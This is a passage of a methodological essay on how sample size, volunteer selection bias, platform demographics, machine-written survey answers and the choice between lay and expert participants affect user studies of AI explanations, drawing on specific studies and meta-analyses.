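The main power analysis in this study determined how many units to test rather than how many people to recruit. The researchers wanted to compare networks, and a few units might not be typical of a network with thousands. In a pilot study, two networks had differed by 10 percentage points, and scores had varied between units with a standard deviation of 15 points. The researchers calculated from this that they needed 86 units per network for 95% power at a stricter significance threshold of 0.01. They chose 84 because 63 people answering 40 questions each would then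 give exactly 30 answers per unit. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the average score of 84 units has a standard error of about 1.6 points. With nine units, the standard error would be 5 points, no matter how many people judged them.

| Experiment | Participants | Units | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, laboratory, experts | 10 | 45 | 92% | 82% |
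| 2020, laboratory, experts and lay people | 23 | 80 (20 per display) | 91% | 72% |
| 2021, online repeat | 260 | 9 | 84% | 65% |
| 2021, online, covered photographs | 250 | 18 | 66–67% | 67% |
| 2023, online, nine networks | over 1,900 | 767 | about 80% | lower in all seven networks tested |

The advantage of photographs appeared in all seven networks for which the researchers tested both kinds of images. Testing several networks was the most important extension, because thousands more participants judging GoogLeNet could not have shown that the finding holds for other networks. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

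The high accuracy of the early experiments held up less well when the test photographs were less extreme. Those experiments had all asked about photographs from the extreme ends of a unit's range, to make the task as easy as possible. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also used slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of a unit's responses. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as examples and fell close to chance with synthetic images. The 92% accuracy from 2020 therefore measures how well people predict a unit's most extreme responses and is little evidence of how well they predict its ordinary behaviour. Adding participants would not have revealed this limitation, because it came from the choice of test images.

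Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore published their data so that others could develop automatic measures that predict human performance. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) later moved in this direction by proposing four computed scores for qualities such as how clearly a unit's example images share a theme. It includes user studies that compare three of the scores with human judgments.

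### Many raters, few explanations

Testing automatic measures against human ratings requires many explanations, because each explanation supplies one pair of values, a computed score and an average human rating. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, March 2026) examined seven common measures of counterfactual explanations, including how many features an explanation changes and how far the changed case lies from the original.

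The team recruited 167 people on Prolific, and each rated 12 explanations for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. This gave 2,004 sets of ratings, about 24 per explanation. But there were only 85 explanations: 30 about whether a mushroom is edible, 30 about levels of obesity and 25 about heart disease. A correlation across the explanations in one of these data sets therefore has a sample size of 25 or 30, not 167 or 2,004.

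Liedeker and colleagues correctly based their power analysis on the number of explanations. They state that 25 or 30 explanations give 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.5. That is true for 30, but 25 give only about 73%. Having more raters would help somewhat, because random noise in the ratings weakens the correlations and averaging over more raters reduces it. But even with perfectly reliable ratings, there would be only 25 or 30 points to correlate.

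Across all 85 explanations, the trust score was the only measure that correlated significantly with overall perceived quality (r = 0.31, p = 0.004). This score is high when the changed case lies much closer to examples of its new class than to those of any other class. Results for the individual data sets conflicted. For mushrooms, people preferred explanations with fewer and smaller changes, with significant correlations between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, the significant correlations were mostly positive, and some suggested a preference for more comprehensive explanations. For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

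These differences may be partly due to chance. With 30 explanations, a correlation has to be at least 0.36 in size to be significant, so the significant ones probably overestimate the true values. The team also calculated 42 correlations per data set, of which about two would be significant by chance alone. The lack of significant correlations for heart disease is only weak evidence that there are none, because with 25 explanations even an observed correlation of zero would have a confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.40.

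Liedeker and colleagues argue that the study was large enough for its purpose, since a measure that could replace human judgment should correlate strongly with people's ratings. That argument is reasonable for the claim that none of the seven measures correlates strongly with the ratings across all three data sets. But the study does not establish that the measures are unrelated to what people value, or that people want different things from explanations about mushrooms than from explanations about obesity. To test for a correlation of 0.3 within each data set, the team would need about 85 explanations per data set instead of 85 in total.

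## Who volunteers, and how does that change the result?

Adding participants or test items reduces random error but not selection bias, which arises when the people who take part differ from the target population in a way that affects the result.

Suppose the coloured words in the film-review study raise scores by 10 percentage points for half of the target population and do nothing for everyone else. The average gain across the population is then 5 points. Suppose also that 4% of the people who benefit answer the researchers' advertisement, but only 1% of the others do. A population of 100,000 would then yield 2,000 volunteers who benefit and 500 who don't. Four fifths of the volunteers benefit, so their average gain is 8 points.

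Recruiting more people through the same advertisement brings the estimate closer to 8, not to 5. The table shows how often a 95% confidence interval would contain the true population average, assuming, as before, that individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points.

| People per group | Width of the interval | Intervals that contain the true average of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ± 6.1 points | 84% |
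| 100 | ± 3.3 points | 58% |
| 300 | ± 1.9 points | 14% |
| 1,000 | ± 1.1 points | under 0.1% |

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) describes the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

With 30 people per group, the standard error (3.1 points) is about as large as the selection bias (3 points). Selection becomes the main problem when researchers pool many small studies. If all the studies recruited on the same platform, the pooled estimate could have a narrow interval around the wrong value.

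### What random assignment protects

With random assignment, people who benefit make up about four fifths of each group of volunteers. The 8-point difference is therefore a fair estimate of what colours do for people who volunteer, but not for everyone who reads reviews online.

Selection distorts the estimated benefit only if volunteering is related to how much a person benefits. If colours added 5 points to everyone's score, the study would find a benefit of about 5 points whoever joined. Volunteers who read better than most people would raise the average equally in the groups with and without colours. So a sample that is younger or better educated than the population can still give an accurate estimate of an effect.

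The bias can go in either direction. People interested in AI may learn more from an explanation because they study it closely, or less because they could already predict the model. If the people who gain nothing volunteered four times as often as those who benefit, the study would find an average gain of 2 points instead of 8.

Random assignment no longer protects the comparison if people drop out afterwards. Suppose the coloured version is tiring and the weakest fifth of that group gives up, while everyone in the plain-text group finishes. The colour group's average would rise by about 0.35 standard deviations, or 4 points, even if the colours helped nobody.

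### How much is a self-selected sample worth?

Meng gives an exact formula for the difference between the average in a sample and the average in the population:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between the outcome and whether a person joined the sample. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however people came to join, provided their recorded answers are true.

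Suppose 100,000 people out of a million volunteer, and ρ is 0.05. Then f is 0.1, the square root is 3, and the error is 0.05 × 3 × σ = 0.15σ. A simple random sample has a standard error of about that size when it contains

n ≈ (f / (1 − f)) / ρ² = (1/9) / 0.0025 ≈ 44 people

The average of the 100,000 volunteers is about as accurate as the average of 44 people chosen at random. Researchers who treated the volunteers as a random sample would calculate a standard error of 0.003σ, but their estimate would be about 50 standard errors from the truth.

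Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. Data from a large election survey suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation that small, the answers of 2.3 million self-selected voters would be about as accurate as those of 400 randomly chosen ones. Matching a sample to the population may not solve this problem. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same method to a poll on the 2024 election and calculates that, in the biggest states, the effective sample size was more than 99% smaller than the actual one.

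A ρ of 0.05 is hardly possible in a small study. If 60 people out of a million joined, it would put their average more than six standard deviations from the population's. It is easier to start from the difference between the volunteers' average and the population's. In the example with 100,000 volunteers, this was 0.15 standard deviations, or 1.8 points on the film-review test. If 60 people come from a group that differs by that much, their average is about as accurate as that of 26 randomly chosen people. With 1,000 volunteers from that group, the equivalent random sample is about 43 people, and it never exceeds 44 however many volunteers join.

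Researchers cannot calculate ρ from the sample alone, because it includes only people who joined. Pollsters can calculate it after an election, when they know the true result, but a team testing an explanation rarely has a true result to compare with.

The formula applies to estimates of a population average, such as the average test score or the share of people who trust an AI model. Meng describes extending it to other quantities as an open problem. In a randomised experiment, a tendency of volunteers to score high raises both groups' averages and largely cancels out of the difference, so it would be wrong to say that an experiment with 100,000 volunteers is only as informative as one with 44 people.

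The formula applies to an experiment if the outcome is the benefit to each person. In the film-review example, σ is 5 points, 2.5% of the population volunteers and ρ is about 0.096, which gives the bias of 3 points. The bias disappears if everyone benefits equally, so that σ is zero, or if the benefit is unrelated to joining, so that ρ is zero.

### From the population to the final sample

A fourfold difference in participation can build up in small steps. People have to be on the platform or in the researchers' network, decide to open the study, pass the screening questions, and finish without being excluded. If people who benefit from the explanations are about 1.4 times as likely as others to get through each of these four steps, they are about four times as likely to appear in the results.

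Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 papers with user studies of AI explanations, all published before August 2022. About 45% reported conventional recruitment, which often means students or colleagues of the researchers, while 29% used Mechanical Turk and 9% used Prolific. Prolific is probably more common now.

People on a platform choose among paid tasks, and a title that mentions AI probably attracts those who like the subject. Some teams select for interest explicitly, as Lincroft and colleagues did by requiring at least moderate interest. Interest probably matters even more when participants are unpaid, as in the CALM study.

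Researchers often admit only people whose earlier work on the platform was nearly always approved. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), a study of persuasion, required an approval rate of at least 97% and at least 100 previous submissions. Such a rule keeps out careless people, but also anyone new to online studies.

In the same study, 1,725 people took part and another 74, about 4% of the total, started but did not finish. Dropout can be much higher in unpaid surveys. When Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers about crowdsourcing, 401 people opened the questionnaire and 162 completed it.

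*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with chatbots, used attention and comprehension questions to screen out 13.6% of people before they began any tasks. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots apologise, removed 13 of 175 participants after the pilot for failed attention checks or poor answers. Checks before random assignment do not bias the comparison between groups, but a comprehension check removes people who struggle with written instructions. These people may also struggle with the explanation, so a study that excludes them can overstate how well the public would understand it.

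### How platform participants differ from the public

Participants in recent American samples differ most clearly from US adults in education. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* recruited 1,510 people on Prolific in March 2026, aiming for a nationally representative sample by gender, race and age. The sample was close on gender and race but somewhat younger than US adults (42.7 years on average, compared with 48.2). In that sample, 58.7% had at least a four-year college degree, compared with 33.6% of US adults. The share was almost the same in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, at 57.9%. That sample also had more Democrats (49%) than Republicans (20%).

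On such platforms, a "representative" sample matches the population on only a few traits. Prolific says its representative samples match the national population on age, sex, and either ethnicity or political affiliation. They do not match it on education or social class. In a small sample, one person may represent a whole subgroup.

Many participants also use AI often. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), half of the 200 Prolific participants used a chatbot daily and another 29% a few times a week. In *Who's Sorry Now*, 86% of the 162 participants reported moderate to high familiarity with chatbots. This does not mean that platform members use AI more than other people, because public use has grown too.

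*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* compares a Prolific sample from 2024 with a nationally representative sample that answered the same survey. The two were similar in age and sex, but the Prolific participants were more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. The national sample also consisted of volunteers, recruited from commercial survey panels, so the comparison may understate how much Prolific participants differ from people who never join a panel.

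Suppose an explanation raises graduates' scores by 10 points and other people's by 2. A sample with 58.7% graduates would show an average gain of 6.7 points, while the average gain for all US adults would be 4.7. Researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented people. But in a study of 60 people with this mix, about 25 would have no degree, leaving 12 or 13 in each of two conditions. The estimated benefit for people without degrees would be very uncertain, and weighting would increase its influence on the overall average.

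Weighting corrects only for characteristics that researchers have measured and whose distribution in the population they know. They can usually weight by education, for example, but not by patience with unfamiliar diagrams. The usual effective sample size for weighted data accounts for the precision lost through weighting. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that it does not account for any selection bias that remains.

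### Which countries and cultures do participants come from?

Peters and Carman found that 99 of the 206 papers they reviewed (48.1%) did not report participants' country or region. They classified the other 107 by whether the participants came from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries, where about 12% of the world's population lives.

| Participants' background | Papers | Share of the 107 |
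|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 87 | 81.3% |
| Mixed | 11 | 10.3% |
| Only non-WEIRD | 9 | 8.4% |

Of these 107 papers, 75 (70.1%) contained conclusions about people, users or humans in general, and 63 of those 75 had only WEIRD participants. Mixed samples were no more common in papers with broad conclusions (7 of 75) than in the others (4 of 32). Peters and Carman found no sign in 193 of the 206 papers (93.7%) that the researchers had considered cultural differences in how people respond to explanations.

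The 70.1% was calculated using the same coding rule as the authors' earlier review, in which one present-tense sentence could make a paper's conclusions count as broad. The two reviews also cover the same years and probably many of the same papers, so they are not independent evidence of overgeneralization. The figures on participants' countries do not depend on this rule and are more reliable.

Peters and Carman recommend Prolific over Mechanical Turk to reach more diverse participants. The gain may be modest, because Prolific says it accepts only people living in most OECD countries (mainly rich democracies) and a few others, such as South Africa. Residents of China and India are excluded.

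### When should such differences matter?

Peters and Carman give one reason to expect cultural differences. In psychological studies, participants from countries such as the US tended to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs or character, while participants from India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China put more weight on social roles, norms and circumstances. Many explanation systems tell users what the AI "thinks" or "knows". Peters and Carman suggest referring to the system's task or to other users instead. A learning app could justify an exercise by saying that it suited most users at the same level, rather than that the app thinks it suits this user.

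Other cultural differences could also matter for design. Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations of ambiguous situations, while American participants preferred simpler ones. East Asian participants tended to group objects by similarity and Western participants by rules, which might affect whether people prefer explanations based on examples or on rules.

All this evidence is indirect. Peters and Carman say they knew of no study that tested whether people from different cultures respond differently to these two kinds of AI explanation, and none of the 206 papers did. Someone who explains a robbery by economic hardship may still want to know which features a loan model used. Most of the findings are also about preferences, and Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiments showed that preferences can be a poor guide to what people learn from an explanation.

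A difference between groups matters if it could plausibly change how much an explanation helps. Language could easily matter for highlighted text, since readers may use word length differently in English than in a language written without spaces between words. Education could matter for explanations that use charts. Nationality seems less likely to change whether people can match two photographs.

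Small studies can rarely show whether an explanation helps graduates more than others, because researchers have to estimate the benefit for each group and compare the two. If 60 people are divided equally by education and condition, there are 15 in each of four groups. On the film-review test, a study of this size has 80% power only if the two benefits differ by at least 17 points, twice the minimum detectable effect for the explanation itself. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 720 people.

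### False claims and inattentive answers

Participants may also misreport their backgrounds. Researchers usually rely on what participants say about themselves, and payment gives people a reason to change their answers, as four applicants to the PatchLens study did.

False claims of eligibility distort a sample most when researchers are recruiting a rare group. Suppose 1 in 100 people on a platform is a nurse, and 2 in 100 of the others would claim to be one for the fee. About two thirds of those who pass the screen would not be nurses. In a study of non-experts, most people are eligible. If 90 in 100 have no AI training and 1 of the other 10 hides their training, only about 1% of those who pass are ineligible. So this problem should usually be smaller in studies of lay people than in online studies of experts.

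Inattentive answers are more likely to hide an effect than to create one. If the same share of participants in each group answer without looking at the explanation, the measured difference between the groups shrinks. When that share is a quarter, a true gain of 8 points appears as 6, and the researchers need almost 1.8 times as many participants for the same statistical power.

### Answers written by language models

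Participants can now paste a study's questions into a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured this in July and August 2025 with a short survey about drones and privacy. They recorded what 250 participants typed, copied and pasted. In most versions of the survey, they suspected AI use if a participant both copied a longer piece of the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted to using AI.

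By these criteria, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Participants on both platforms needed an approval rate above 98%, so this requirement did not prevent the problem. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. This may mean that some people or groups were running several Mechanical Turk accounts.

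The figure for Prolific is based on 4 people out of 50, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%. The difference between the platforms is still far too large to be due to chance. Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions. A participant may have pasted an answer they wrote in another program, and one who retyped a chatbot's answer would have escaped notice.

Other estimates vary because researchers measured different things. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used language models for open questions. In the paper's own survey, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing had noticed machine-written ones. This figure doesn't show what share of the answers were machine-written. The sample was also self-selected, and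 researchers who had had trouble with such answers may have been more willing to respond.

Machine-written answers do the most direct harm when a study asks open questions, such as what confused people about an explanation. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the answers suspected of being machine-written were longer, covered more themes and were more alike than the rest. A team could easily mistake this similarity for agreement among users.

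Multiple-choice answers may be affected too. Participants suspected of using AI to write their answers differed significantly from the others on six of nine opinion questions, and only 67.4% of them passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others. Current chatbots answered the check correctly, so Xu and Malkin suspect that these participants used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves.

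If the suspected participants ignored the explanation and made up 8% of the sample, they would reduce a true gain of 6 points to a measured gain of 5.5. If they made up 83.7%, the measured gain would be only 1 point, and researchers would need almost 40 times as many people to detect it. The result is harder to predict if participants show the explanation to a chatbot, because the study then partly measures the chatbot's understanding.

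### Do countermeasures work?

Prolific's customer page *Don't let participant recruitment slow your research down* advertises more than 35 checks on participants. The low rate of suspected AI use suggests that these checks may help, but the two platforms may also attract different people.

Some researchers take their own precautions against participants using AI. Among those who had done so in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, about two thirds warned participants not to use AI and about a third disabled copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to avoid AI and found no suspected cases. The drop from 4 suspected cases to 0 could be due to chance, but adding such a request takes little effort.

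Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Another 13.7% sent no keystroke data, possibly because they had disabled the survey's code.

Some common checks for machine-written answers are unreliable. Among the researchers who had noticed such answers, 63.6% named unusually fast completion as a sign. But the suspected participants in Xu and Malkin's survey took longer than the others (a median of about 10 minutes compared with 6), although this difference was not statistically significant. Asking people directly didn't help on Prolific either, because everyone denied using AI, including those whose behaviour suggested they had used it.

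These figures date from before AI agents that can operate a web browser were widely available. Xu and Malkin tested several such agents and found that they often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer. This behavior depends on how companies train their agents and could change with any new version, so the rates from 2025 may already be too low.

### When do online samples give the right effect?

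The best defence of online samples comes from political scientists, who have run many of the same survey experiments with online volunteers and nationally representative samples. The average effects were often similar, even though the two groups differed in age, education and politics.

Meng's formula suggests one possible reason. Many of the survey experiments tested how a short text or a change of wording affects opinions, and such effects may not vary much between people. The benefit of an AI explanation may depend more on what people already know and how much effort they put in, and both probably affect who volunteers for a study about AI. Similar results in political science are therefore encouraging, but they can't replace a comparison that uses AI explanations.

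The finding also concerns effects rather than levels, so it does not justify using the share of Prolific participants who trust an AI model as an estimate for the public. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* calls its 200 participants laypeople but avoids using them to estimate public opinion.

Participants must also answer attentively. In 2025, 84% of answers on Mechanical Turk were suspect, so older evidence that effects measured there match those from representative samples may no longer apply.

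The sample has to include some of the people to whom researchers want to apply the result. If a study on Prolific has only a few participants over 70, weighting can increase their influence, but it can't make up for the absence of people who avoid online platforms altogether. To learn whether an explanation in a bank's letter or on a hospital's screen helps those people, researchers have to recruit them in some other way.

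## Can non-experts in a short session stand in for the people who will use the system?

Most people who read a bank's explanation of why it turned down their loan know little about AI, so researchers should test such explanations on lay people, ideally including some who have applied for loans. The same applies to explanations in a chatbot that the general public uses.

Other explanation systems are for people with special knowledge. A doctor may know no more about AI than a crowdworker does, but knows what the disease looks like. A researcher who studies the inner workings of language models knows how such models compute their outputs. When lay participants replace either of them, researchers need evidence that they respond to the explanation in the same way. Most studies also replace the user's work with a simpler task, and months of use with a single session. Both changes can affect the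 result even when the participants are the intended users.

### How training in AI changes what people see

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on an undergraduate AI course with 83 crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk. Unlike most studies that recruit lay people, it checked participants' technical background. The crowdworkers had to report having no knowledge of programming or AI, and everyone took a knowledge test. The two groups were similar in age and education.

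Participants imagined they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots fetching food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The robots made identical moves, so only their explanations differed. One gave reasons in ordinary language. Another only announced its moves, such as "I will move right". The third displayed its estimates of how good each possible move was, as unlabelled numbers. Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed.

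Overall, both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons highest, but they disagreed about the other two. The students tended to rank the robot with numbers higher than the crowdworkers did (about 2.2 times the odds of a higher rank), while the crowdworkers tended to rank the robot that announced its moves higher than the students did (twice the odds).

The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements (p = 0.002) but still considered the robot that displayed numbers more intelligent (p = 0.011). Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have. Many students thought they could use the numbers to debug the robot, although the numbers do not show why it valued one move above another. Some crowdworkers also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence, precisely because they could not understand them.

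Ehsan and colleagues would have found that reasons beat bare announcements on all five qualities if they had studied only the students, but they would have found a significant advantage only on friendliness if they had studied only the crowdworkers. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the robot that gave reasons. They differed in how they ranked the robot that made bare announcements, on all five qualities.

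The study measured opinions and didn't ask participants to predict or correct a robot's behaviour. The groups also differed in more than general AI training, because the students had recently taken exams on reinforcement learning, the technique that produced the robots' numbers. Their interest in the numbers may therefore be unusually strong. The students were also standing in for future developers of AI systems, the group Ehsan and colleagues wanted to learn about.

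### Lay people and AI researchers judging the same kind of images

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked people whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence score. Some also saw a heatmap of the pixels that had influenced the label, and others saw the three most similar photographs among the classifier's training examples for that label.

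Nguyen and colleagues recruited 320 lay participants from Prolific for their main study. Of these, 161 judged photographs of a wide range of animals and objects, and 159 judged photographs of dog breeds. Each person judged 30 photographs with one kind of help, and each kind of help had at least 30 users. The researchers then repeated part of the study with 11 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision.

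| Help in addition to the label | Lay people, general images | Lay people, dog breeds | AI researchers, general images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% | not tested |
| Score and heatmap (GradCAM method) | 72.6% | 60.6% | 68.0% (5 people) |
| Score and similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% | 76.7% (6 people) |

Nguyen and colleagues write that similar photographs were significantly more useful to the AI researchers than heatmaps, but they report no test of this. The published averages and standard deviations give a difference of 8.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 19 and a p-value of about 0.09. This calculation allows for the much wider spread of scores in the heatmap group. A test that assumes equal spread gives a p-value of about 0.05, so whether the difference counts as significant depends on the choice of test, a choice that would hardly matter in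 a larger study.

Groups of five and six people are also too small to show whether AI researchers differ from lay people. Similar photographs beat heatmaps by 8.7 points among the researchers and by 3.5 points among lay participants. The two advantages differ by about 5 points, with an interval from roughly −5 to 16.

The study of general images also included lay participants only if they answered all ten check questions correctly, but did not hold experts to this rule. The experts' average scores on those questions imply that one person in each expert group got one wrong. Applying the lay rule would have excluded both, leaving four experts in one group and five in the other.

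The results for dog photographs suggest that knowledge of the subject can matter a great deal. Showing lay participants similar photographs raised their accuracy by 3.6 points on general images but lowered it by 4.5 points on dogs. The three photographs often showed a breed that looked almost the same as the dog being identified, and lay people could not tell the two apart. A dog breeder might have used the same photographs well. For the same reason, a lay sample is a poor guide to whether seeing similar scans would help a radiologist.

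The choice of test images also affected which kind of help appeared to work best. The classifier had mislabelled two thirds of the images in the pool, half of them because Nguyen and colleagues had altered the pixels slightly to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group's score on the dogs. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered photographs, weighted by how often each type occurs in the original collection. On that measure, people who saw similar photographs did best on dogs, with 82.9% correct, compared with 81.1% for the classifier alone. The same participants' scores on the full pool had made this explanation look harmful.

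### The same kind of people with a different task

Buçinca and colleagues ran experiments on the fat content of meals that varied the task but not the type of participant. Both experiments used American adults from Mechanical Turk, the same 24 photographs and the same two kinds of explanation, in counterbalanced order. In the proxy task, participants saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, they judged the meals themselves without seeing the true fat content.

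Preferences and trust both reversed between the two tasks, from similar plates to ingredient lists. In the proxy task, people predicted the AI's answer correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and they did equally badly with both when the explanation contained an error. These results gave no sign of the advantage that similar plates had in the decision task when the AI's advice was wrong (p = 0.01). Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

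The evidence against relying on ratings is stronger than the evidence against proxy tasks. A team that chose an explanation by its ratings in the proxy task would have picked similar plates, which turned out to be better for catching errors, while ratings from the decision task would have led the team to pick the ingredient lists. The ratings from the more realistic task were therefore more misleading, at least for this outcome. The decision task was itself only fairly realistic, because participants did not have to eat the meals.

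In the decision task, the 19 people who received advice without explanations were right 68% of the time, compared with 74% for the 65 people who saw explanations (p = 0.02). However, this test treated the 2,016 answers from the 84 people as independent. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.2, so the overall benefit of explanations is much less certain than the paper suggests. The comparison for wrong advice does not have this problem, because it compared each person's results under one kind of explanation with the same person's results under the other.

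Even the way researchers observe a task may affect the outcome. Buçinca and colleagues asked another 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task in person and say what they were thinking. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most participants in the proxy task had. Talking through each decision may have made them study the explanations more closely. This is only a suspicion, because the group was small and came from a different population.

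### Fraud analysts and a substitute for peer review

*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes a test with professionals doing their usual kind of work. At an online retailer, a model scores each payment for fraud risk, and analysts accept or decline the payments with inconclusive scores. They work in a web interface that shows details such as the shipping address and billing email. In the study, the analysts judged payments in this interface using the model's risk score and an explanation.

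Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, modified an earlier study of e-commerce fraud. They removed simplifying assumptions that had made the original differ from how a company would use the system. Their conclusions were "drastically different" from those of the original, and they found no evidence that any of three popular explanation methods added value. The earlier study was apparently the one with the retailer's analysts. If so, the participants in both studies were professionals, and recruiting the right people had not been enough to prevent a misleading result.

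Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, summarise this work and a second project. The fraud study tested LIME and two other methods that also score how much each feature contributed. None improved the analysts' decisions compared with seeing the model's score alone. The study was hard to organise because analysts had to take time away from their regular work for it.

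Chen and Talwalkar conclude that existing explanation methods are not useful for decision-making, which is broader than the evidence allows. Finding no evidence of a benefit in one fraud-detection task doesn't rule out a small benefit there or a larger one elsewhere. If the true benefit were close to 0.09 standard deviations, the average in Haag's meta-analysis, a study would probably miss it even with as many analysts as a company could spare.

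The second project was about conferences, where senior reviewers match each submitted paper to a suitable reviewer from a list that a model has drawn up. An expert on peer review helped to design the study, but the participants were not senior reviewers, and instead of matching papers they read a short summary and looked for the article it described among several candidates. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods thought they were helpful, yet they made significantly worse decisions than people without highlights.

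A different kind of highlighting did improve participants' decisions. It marked the sentences in each candidate article that resembled the summary, and did not explain the model. Chen and Talwalkar planned to test it in more realistic settings. Until such tests are done, both results from this project apply only to substitutes doing a proxy task. They are useful warnings for designers of conference software, but they do not show what senior reviewers would do.

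Chen and Talwalkar suggest a preliminary test with a machine-learning model, to avoid using professionals' time on explanations that cannot help. Researchers train the model on the information a person would see, such as the payment details, the risk score and the explanation, and check how well it predicts whether the payment was fraudulent. If adding the explanation does not improve the predictions, it probably contains little that an analyst could use. On the fraud data, the test gave the same negative result as the study with analysts. Chen and Talwalkar do not think the test can replace a user study, because a model may exploit patterns that people overlook.

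### One session and thirty decisions

A fraud analyst may use the same system every day for years and gradually learn when to distrust it. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined how much opportunity studies give people to learn this way. They recoded the 74 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which had found that people working with AI do worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

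The typical study had a single session without practice. Participants made a median of 30 decisions, as many as someone reviewing 20 payments an hour would make in an hour and a half. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants during the main task whether their answers were right, although the paper lists 11 publications for these studies. All the results came from laboratory or online experiments, not routine work.

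Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without such feedback. They took the performance of people with AI and subtracted that of people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, in standard deviations. The ranges in the table are credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right.

| Condition | Number of results | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 95% credible interval |
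|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| No explanations, no feedback | 124 | −0.14 | −0.40 to 0.10 |
| Feedback, no explanations | 74 | −0.02 | −0.41 to 0.28 |

Among the results with explanations, those with feedback were better by 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help only when people can find out how reliable the AI is.

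This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from at most five publications, and three of the tasks were in a single paper. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may have had better results for other reasons, such as easier tasks. Berger and colleagues checked many such differences one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same. Still, the interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and the interval for the difference begins at zero.

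The figure of −0.31 compares people who had AI advice and explanations with either people alone or the AI alone, whichever performed better (often the AI). So it also does not show that explanations made people perform worse. Measuring the effect of the explanations requires a comparison with people who received the same advice without them, as in Haag's meta-analysis.

If feedback matters, short studies without it may underestimate how much explanations can help regular users. Averages over a whole session may also hide learning, and only three of the studies with feedback reported how people's use of the AI changed over time. But regular users do not always get good feedback. An analyst who declines a payment may never find out whether it was fraudulent, and a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. A study that reveals the correct answer after every decision could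 therefore overestimate the benefit in such jobs.

For some explanations, a short session is realistic. A loan applicant usually reads a rejection letter once or twice and gets no practice at interpreting it. Lay people who see the letter once in a study are a good match for real applicants in knowledge and reading time, although they have less reason to read carefully than someone who needs the money.

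### When a lay sample is the better choice

Professionals are scarce and expensive, so studies with them are often very small. A large study of lay people can estimate the effect on professionals better than a small study of professionals can, if the two groups respond similarly enough.

If researchers recruit 120 lay people, 60 for each of two conditions, their estimate of the effect has a standard error of about 0.18 standard deviations, plus a bias equal to the difference between the true effects on lay people and on professionals. A study with six professionals per condition has no such bias, but its standard error is 0.58. The lay study is closer to the truth on average if the square root of the sum of its squared standard error and squared bias is less than 0.58.

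| Professionals per group | The lay study is more accurate if the two true effects differ by less than |
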